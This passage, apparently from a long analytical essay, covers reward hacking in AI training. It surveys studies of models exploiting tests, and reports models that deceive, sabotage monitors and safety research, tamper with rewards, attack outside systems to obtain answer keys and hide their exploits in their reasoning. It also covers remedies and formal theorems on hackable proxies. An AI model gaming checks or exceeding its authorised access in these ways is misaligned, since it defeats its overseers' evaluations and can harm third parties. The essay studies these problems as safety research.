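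The exact figures for V3 are hard to reconcile with the size of the experiment. Thaman lists exploit rates between 0.4% and 0.8%, but a single exploit would have given a higher rate. The model did 10 instances of each type of job, with six steps each, plus 35 linked sequences across all types. Even if every sequence had belonged to one type, that type would have had 95 scored results, and one exploit would have been just over 1% of them. The figures may be weighted in some way, but the difference between the models is far too large to depend on this discrepancy.

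Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all of their later training. V3 may have learned to avoid shortcuts from example answers that R1-Zero was not trained on, which would explain part of the gap. Testing the shared base model would help separate the effects of the two models' later training, but Thaman did not include it among the 13 models he evaluated.

### Loopholes in production training

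In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how learning exploits affects a model's wider behaviour. They taught models about exploits, through the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained them on coding tasks where the exploits worked. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that learning to exploit the tasks drastically raised the rates of deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed such behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

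Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce both versions with open models. The "(Some)" in the title indicates that the attempt partly succeeded.

Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), used loopholes that had arisen by themselves. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned the exploits and also behaved much worse in simulated cybersecurity tests, where it left its assigned area and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons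 to satisfy a grader. The model's starting version never made unauthorised attacks.

In tests without a clear grader, or without a harmful option that would score well, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, whereas sabotage had increased in the 2025 study. Both experiments show that exploits can lead to other misbehaviour, but the kind of misbehaviour differed.

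Comparing the model with its starting point shows that the extra training changed it. Measuring how much of the change came from the loopholes would also require a model with the same amount of training on repaired environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses such a control on a smaller scale. It trained some models on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and others on a version of the environment with the known loopholes closed.

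Qi and colleagues' model is also relevant to the disagreement between Alex Turner and Paul Christiano about whether agents come to pursue reward. In its written reasoning, the model expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, which is closer to the policy Christiano described. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this question more directly by giving a model beliefs about what a grader and a user each preferred, then putting those preferences in conflict. According to Rogero, OpenAI's o3 favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training went on.

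### Permission to exploit

A developer who can't close every loophole can try to limit what the model learns from exploiting them. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues propose in *Inoculation Prompting* that developers tell the model to misbehave during training and remove the instruction afterwards. For coding, the training prompt would say that exploiting the tests is acceptable, or explicitly ask the model to do it.

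This follows from Turner's point that an update strengthens whatever computation led to the reward. If the prompt forbids exploits and the model uses one anyway, the update may strengthen a tendency to disregard instructions. When the prompt permits exploits, the model can produce one just by following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it anything about cheating in general. Rogero nevertheless describes the reason this approach works as poorly understood.

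Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which the prompt described the exploits. They used five types of prompt, ranging from requesting the exploits to forbidding them. Forbidding the exploits delayed them and made them less common, but all four models still learned them, and their written reasoning often concealed this.

Rogero counts permitting exploits among the more successful remedies in Anthropic's 2025 study, though the method's developers recommend it only alongside other remedies. Results elsewhere have been mixed. In the Countdown experiment, permitting exploits during training nearly eliminated them once the researchers withdrew permission, but the model solved far fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. *Steering RL training*, which compares several remedies, found that permission gave modest protection, varied a lot between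 runs and reduced performance.

How models are given permission to exploit tests may matter too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, researchers fine-tuned models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They conclude that this did not stop misbehaviour from spreading after the models learned to exploit the tests.

None of these prompts changes the reward. An exploit still scores as much as a real solution, so a model that is using one gets no higher reward for learning the task.

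### What finished models do

All the experiments described so far, except the DeepSeek comparison, followed a model through training. Most public evidence, however, comes from tests of finished models, which show what a model does under certain conditions but not which part of its training caused that behavior.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Cheating makes the estimate hard to interpret, because counting successful exploits as completed tasks raises it and counting them as failures lowers it. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model METR tested in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way, and that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the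 model's abilities.

Rogero also reproduces results from METR tests in 2025 in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts. When the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. Asking the model not to cheat left the rate at 80%, and asking it not to reward hack reduced the rate to 70%.

In June 2026 the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This is a fault in a benchmark because the score is supposed to measure whether the model can solve the problem. In ordinary work, a human programmer might look up a solution too, and that may be what the user wants.

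Some misbehaviour in tests has affected real systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its usual cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

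Anthropic suspects that loopholes in training contributed to the incidents with its own models, but it said in a September 2026 assessment that it could not identify a single root cause. The experiment with 80 environments shows that training on exploits can produce similar behaviour. This makes the suspicion reasonable but does not establish what happened in the production models.

### Exploits that pass between agents

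A model can also pick up an exploit from another model's code without further training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues used two of the open models that had learned exploits as teammates for 14 other models. Each of the 14 saw several of a teammate's submissions for other problems, all of which had passed the ordinary tests, and then wrote its own code. The table shows how often some of the 14 submitted an exploit when the teammate was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

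| Model | With 3 examples | With 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The second teammate's exploit spread less. The researchers explain that the first exploit looks like reusable test equipment, while the second is a bare command with no visible connection to the task. Teammates that had only read the documents, or had been trained only with reinforcement learning, passed on almost nothing.

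The team also removed the original teammate and let each new model learn from the submissions of the one before. Exploits mostly died out over the full set of problems but persisted in several chains on hard ones. A short calculation based on their assumptions shows why. Let *k* be the number of examples, *θ* the chance that a model copies an exploit when one of the examples contains it, and *u* the chance that it passes honestly when none do. While exploits are rare, each step multiplies their share of passing submissions by about:

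kθ/u

With five examples, a 4% chance of copying and an 80% chance of passing honestly, the factor is 0.25, so the exploit disappears. If the chance of passing honestly is 10%, the factor is 2, and the exploit's share doubles at each step. Dividing by *u* works like dividing by average fitness in the selection equation, since an exploit spreads faster when the alternatives succeed less often.

Systems of several agents can favour exploits even if no agent copies them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that a program that assigns tasks to agents could come to favour agents that used exploits.

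### Comparing rates across models

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that safety results for different models are hard to compare, because organisations use different test procedures, threat models, numbers of attempts and judges. Their review of 373 studies treats METR's earlier cases as examples from particular tasks and set-ups, which can't show how common cheating is. Even on the same test, a difference in cheating rates does not separate the effects of scale and training, because models from different companies differ in size, data, training and safety measures at once, and most of the details are not public.

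The hard versions of Thaman's tasks have more data, tighter limits and more checks, but the same shortcuts are available.

| Model | Jobs done correctly | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

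Opus 4.5 and o3 did almost equally well on the tasks but had very different exploit rates, so skill at the tasks can't fully explain the rates. Thaman points out that at each of four companies, the model that relied more on reinforcement learning for its reasoning had the higher rate. In the Anthropic comparison, though, the newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, exploited less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Rogero, results from other benchmarks conflict on whether more capable models exploit more often.

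The objection is a good reason not to infer the effect of training from a ranking of finished models. It is much weaker against Countdown-Code and the study of 80 environments, which compare a model with earlier versions of itself. Thaman also compares the same models on standard and hard versions of tasks, and none exploited less on the hard versions.

### Repaired environments and hidden tests

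The most direct remedy is to close the loopholes. Thaman protected the files used for grading, checked submissions more strictly, verified intermediate steps and gave the models less access to unrelated files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs done correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These models had already finished training and had never trained against the new protections. A model still in training makes many more attempts and learns from every one that passes, so the remaining 0.8% would matter more during training.

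Hidden tests stop a model from storing the expected answers, but they don't protect the software that runs the tests. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues' strict checker ran the tests in isolation, which blocked the three known exploits. But it used the same inputs as the ordinary tests, and the Qwen models passed it mainly by storing answers. A developer needs both isolation and inputs that the model has not seen.

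Hidden tests may also lead models to take more shortcuts. In Thaman's linked sequences, exploit rates rose sharply once a sequence reached five steps. The fifth step is the first one graded on criteria that the model can't see, and Thaman suggests that models turn to shortcuts when they can't check their own work. Longer sequences are also harder, so this explanation is uncertain.

Khalifa and colleagues note that a solution can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary bug, so they used a second model to judge which solutions were cheating.

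The researchers also tried reducing the reward for exploits. With their largest penalty, the reward was 0.25 for an exploit, 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a failure. This kept exploits below 20% while the model kept improving at the puzzle, and the share of cheating solutions on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%.

However, under the GRPO formula, a partial penalty discourages exploits only on problems that the model can sometimes solve honestly. If a group contains one exploit and seven failures, the exploit's advantage is 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.25, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. If two of the seven failures were honest solutions instead, the average reward would rise to 0.28, and an exploit with a reward of 0.25 would fall below it. Giving detected exploits no reward would avoid this weakness.

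Any penalty depends on detecting the exploit. *Steering RL training* found that penalties worked better than screening, but that they reduced coding performance more when the monitor was inaccurate. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Rogero adds that penalising a model for what its written reasoning reveals can teach it to hide that reasoning and keep using the exploit.

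In the Countdown experiment, removing the exploits, which made up 1.2% of the examples, before fine-tuning worked best. Exploits then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. But the researchers could find every exploit only because they had an exact check of the original puzzle, which developers of larger coding tasks seldom have. The method also can't help when a model discovers the exploit by itself, as two of the eight models did.

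Anthropic reports that it is hard to keep a large collection of environments free of loopholes. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after the model began addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in its production training for loopholes, broken tasks or other faults. It repaired these before using them again. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

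## When a higher score guarantees a better outcome

Anthropic had to find and repair the loopholes in its training environments one by one. Nobody would need to look for loopholes if a score never rose when the outcome got worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a score is almost never possible, though this result has less bearing on ordinary training than it seems to.

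### Hackable and unhackable scores

Skalse and colleagues compare a proxy with the *true reward*, a hypothetical reward that measures the intended outcome exactly. For a given set of policies, the pair is *hackable* if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

As an illustration, suppose that a coding model can use three strategies when it has to fix a faulty program:

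| Strategy | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the program fully | 10 | 8 |
| Repair part of it | 6 | 5 |
| Tamper with the tests | 0 | 9 |

The score correctly ranks a full repair above a partial one, so if the model can only use these two strategies, a higher score always means a better result. If it can also tamper with the tests, switching from a full repair to tampering raises the score from 8 to 9 but lowers the true reward from 10 to 0. Whether the score is safe or hackable therefore depends on whether the search can reach the tampering strategy.

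Suppose the developer improves the tests so that tampering earns 5, the same as a partial repair. The score still doesn't separate those two strategies, but switching between any of the three strategies can no longer raise the score while lowering the true reward, so the score and the true reward are an unhackable pair.

But a policy can also choose among strategies at random, which makes the pair hackable again. A model that always makes partial repairs has a score of 5 and a true reward of 6. A model that makes a full repair 10% of the time and tampers the other 90% has an average score of 5.3 and an average true reward of 1.

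### Why random choice makes nearly every proxy hackable

The main theorem applies to any environment with a finite number of situations and actions. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order (equivalent) or one gives every policy the same return (trivial). Adding a potential-based shaping reward produces an equivalent reward because it doesn't change the ranking. If neither reward is trivial, even a slight difference in ranking makes the pair hackable.

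The proof relies on *visit counts*. Let F(s, a) be the average number of times that a policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later visits discounted. The policy's average return is then:

J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

The sum runs over all situations and actions. Each visit contributes its reward, so the return is a linear function of the visit counts, for the proxy and the true reward alike. A linear function rises fastest in the same direction everywhere. Let **a** be that direction for the proxy and **b** for the true reward, both scaled to length 1, and consider a small step in the direction **a** − **b**. The two returns change at rates proportional to:

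- proxy: **a** · (**a** − **b**) = 1 − **a** · **b**
- true reward: **b** · (**a** − **b**) = **a** · **b** − 1

If the directions differ, **a** · **b** is less than 1, so the proxy rises and the true reward falls. The only exceptions are when both directions are the same, which makes the rankings identical, or when one of the rewards is constant.

This argument works only if a policy can change slightly in any direction. Skalse and colleagues show that this is possible whenever the set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning a region where every action probability can go up or down a little. Such a region still exists if the agent is restricted to policies within a small margin of the best return, or to policies that choose one action with near certainty in each situation.

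For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists, one that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They gradually change the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, and the changed reward does not reverse the original order of any pair. The improved tests in the coding example create this kind of tie.

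*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a gap in this result. With only two policies of different value, a proxy must rank them correctly (equivalent), reverse them (hackable) or tie them (trivial). The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

The finite case includes all policies that never choose at random, but finding a safe proxy for them still takes care. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. Rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. When the rooms differ in value, rewarding them equally is only sometimes safe. It is safe if the attic,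 bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the robot would wrongly favour cleaning the other two rooms over cleaning the kitchen alone.

Policy-gradient training adjusts probabilities continuously, so the result for finite sets doesn't protect it.

### The same result for faulty simulators

Karl Sims reasonably rewarded simulated creatures for swimming speed, but they exploited the physics engine. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to such cases by keeping the reward fixed and comparing a simulator with reality. If the ranking of policies in the simulator differs even slightly from the ranking in reality, and neither ranking is trivial, then some switch from one policy to another is an improvement in the simulator but makes things worse in reality. Returns are not linear in the simulator's probabilities, so the proof uses gradients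 at each policy instead. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies helps less here, because even then there may be no simulator that is both safe and useful.

The paper also gives a more practical result that ignores small disagreements. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let *ε* be the largest disagreement that the designer will tolerate. A disagreement counts only if the simulator prefers one policy by more than *ε* and reality prefers the other by more than *ε*. Let *δ* be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next situation after any action. No disagreement counts as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most:

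H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With *ε* = 1 and an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Planning about ten times as far, 101 steps ahead, requires a simulator 100 times as accurate, with an error of 0.01%. This is a worst-case limit, and a particular simulator may be safe for much longer.

### What happens to qualities the score leaves out

Neither theorem gives the size of the damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that the damage can be very large when the things people value compete for limited resources and the score omits some of them.

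One of the paper's examples is a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the score includes only those two.

Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement, which are scored, and 7 each for diversity and well-being, which are not. It then shifts resources evenly from the unscored pair to the scored pair, and none of the four values can fall below zero.

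| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile, because revenue and engagement are scarce and easy to increase. After the midpoint, each further point of score does more harm than good, but the score keeps rising.

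Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted quality ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower that quality a little more, spend the freed resources on a scored one and raise the score again. They also show when the total value becomes as low as one likes, which requires several assumptions:

- More of any quality is always better, but uses up resources.
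- The score rises with each quality it includes, and the system keeps optimising until it approaches the highest possible score.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when extra gains become less valuable or more costly.
- At least one omitted quality can fall far enough to do serious harm.

The recommender in the table violates the last assumption because nothing can fall below zero, so its total value never drops below 14.1. In a real system, the search might also stop before the harmful part of the path, as many searches in the earlier cases did.

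Holding the omitted qualities constant would make any gain in score a real gain, but in this example no gain would be possible. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, users have no spare attention, and revenue and engagement are already at their best combination.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell improve the outcome further by letting people change the score as the system runs. The designers could first reward revenue and diversity while holding engagement and well-being constant, which would bring revenue and diversity to 5 each. They could then do the same with engagement and well-being and reach the best possible total of 20. This requires a system that can hold chosen qualities constant, and designers who know which qualities currently matter most and least.

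If the system can trade away qualities the score omits, people need to revise the score before the system has changed the world too much. The system must also not waste resources. Otherwise, it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

In the recommender, the decline came from diminishing returns. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that a similar rise and fall can occur even though returns are linear in visit counts. The cause is that visit counts have limits; for example, a robot can't take a road more than 100% of the time.

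A hypothetical delivery robot makes two choices on every trip. Let *x* be how often it takes a short road instead of a long one, and *y* how often it cuts across a flower bed. The score counts only the time saved and is x + 0.2y. The true reward also counts the damaged flowers and is x − 0.3y. The robot starts by choosing at random, with both *x* and *y* at 0.5.

Training shifts the robot's behavior in the direction that raises the score fastest. At first this mostly means taking the short road more often, which raises both rewards. Once the robot always takes the short road, *x* can't rise any further, and the robot can raise its score only by trampling more flowers.

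| Stage of training | *x* | *y* | Score | True reward | True reward if the bed is gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Always takes the short road | 1 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| Also always cuts across | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

In the last column, the supposed flower bed is a gravel path that saves the robot some wear, and the true reward is x + 0.3y.

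With more situations and actions, the path meets more limits and changes direction at each one, and any of these turns might take it away from the true reward. The risk grows as training continues, because each stretch of the path raises the score more slowly than the one before. When the score rises more slowly, a smaller difference between the proxy and the true reward can be enough to make the true reward fall.

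This gives Karwowski and colleagues their stopping rule. The designer supplies *θ*, the largest possible angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward rise fastest. Training stops when:

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin(θ) × fastest possible rate of gain

The distance is measured in visit counts. For the delivery robot, the angle is 28° and the fastest rate of gain is 1.02, so the threshold is 0.48. The score rises at a rate of 1.02 until the robot always takes the short road, then at 0.2, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops training at the point shown in the middle row of the table.

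Stopping there avoids a loss of 0.12 if there are flowers, but gives up a gain of 0.12 if there is gravel. The score is the same in both cases and the gravel reward lies within the 28° limit, so the rule has to guard against the worse possibility.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real projects go wrong. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer's limit on the angle is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Calculating visit counts takes a lot of computation in large environments.

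*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers optimisation whose strength is controlled by a single setting, such as the number of responses in best-of-*n* sampling. It proves that, under quite general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as this setting increases. A developer who sees a real decline therefore needn't expect a later recovery. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores also have at most one turning point. The paper calls one of its theorems "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but its result also allows the true reward to never decline.

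### How much the theorems imply

The hackability theorem guarantees that a harmful switch exists, but not that training will make the switch or that the loss will be large.

With the improved tests, the coding model's scores of 8, 5 and 5 are hackable if it can choose at random, but always making full repairs still earns both the highest score and the highest true reward. A search that found the best-scoring policy would therefore do no harm.

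Harmful switches exist even among policies close to the best one, but the harm is small. A model that makes partial repairs 3% of the time and full repairs otherwise scores 7.91 and has a true reward of 9.88. A model that tampers 2% of the time and makes full repairs otherwise scores 7.94 and has a true reward of 9.80. Switching from the first model to the second raises the score and lowers the true reward, as the theorem predicts, but the true reward falls by only 0.08.

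Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts disagreements between the reward and the intended goal that are no cause for concern. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because the robot would score badly if it solved climate change instead of washing dishes, but training is very unlikely to discover that policy.

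They nevertheless conclude that rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. They recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it. They also doubt that a reward for a narrow task can be safe when people care about much more than that task. The theorem supports these conclusions if "safe" means that no harmful switch exists, but most engineers would accept a weaker standard.

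### Unavoidable or manageable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation and not a bug that developers can fix. They adapt a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed for employees whose work is only partly measured. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number *λ* between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's real goals. If a quality is worth *w* to the designer and the evaluation rewards it with weight *r*, the agent gives it a weight of:

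- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't

The agent therefore puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation misses, and the total value falls short of the best possible.

The size of the shortfall depends partly on *λ*. Suppose that two qualities matter equally, each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one, with the correct weight. At *λ* = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, and the total value is 5% below the best possible. At *λ* = 0.9, it spends 99% there, and the total value is 23% below. Wang and Huang count both cases as reward hacking because they compare the agent with a perfect one. By that standard, hacking is unavoidable, but people also fall short of perfection in almost any job.

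They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the number of possible interactions grows with the number of pairs of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities they cover shrinks towards zero. This assumes that a fixed fraction of pairs adds a separate quality to check, and that each check has a minimum cost.

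One of their supporting arguments seems wrong to me. They say that a single score for the whole task can't solve the problem because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But the designer's true objective in their model is also a single number, so a single score can work if it responds correctly to every quality. They also conjecture, without claiming a proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start to undermine the evaluation itself.

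In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the requirement for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive" and argue that designers choose proxies that work for behaviour they already know. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as people drive in the usual way. This reasoning led to the correlation-based definition of reward hacking that Liu and colleagues later adopted. Under that definition, even a mediocre improvement on the reference policy doesn't count as hacking.

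Laidlaw and colleagues report that ORPO, their penalty for departing from the reference policy, prevented hacking and improved the true reward in realistic tests, including traffic control and language-model training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that its repaired proxy can't lead to a worse result than the reference policy's.

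In the original coding example, a full repair scores 8, a partial repair 5 and tampering 9. Suppose the reference policy makes full and partial repairs 49.5% of the time each and tampers 1% of the time. Its average true reward is 7.92, and the score's correlation with the true reward is 0.85. Training on the score alone would still favour tampering, which would reduce the true reward to zero.

The lower bound from Liu and colleagues, which uses the correlation and the chi-squared divergence, guarantees that always making full repairs will improve the true reward by at least 1.5 points. For constant tampering, it allows a loss of up to 7.9 points, which is the loss that would occur. Training on this bound instead of the score would therefore produce full repairs.

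The calculation required a correlation that covered tampering. If the developer had used only full and partial repairs to estimate the correlation, it would have been 1, and the bound would have predicted that tampering also improves the outcome. The stopping rule has the same weakness, because the developer needs to know the angle between the proxy and a true reward that nobody has written down.

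I think the theorems support both readings, because each uses a different standard. Some gap between score and outcome is nearly certain in a rich task, but limiting the search can keep its effects small if the developer knows roughly how large the gap is. The developer has to learn this from something other than the score. Karwowski and colleagues, who measure the gap as an angle, suggest estimating it from expert judgements, even if these are too expensive to use throughout training.
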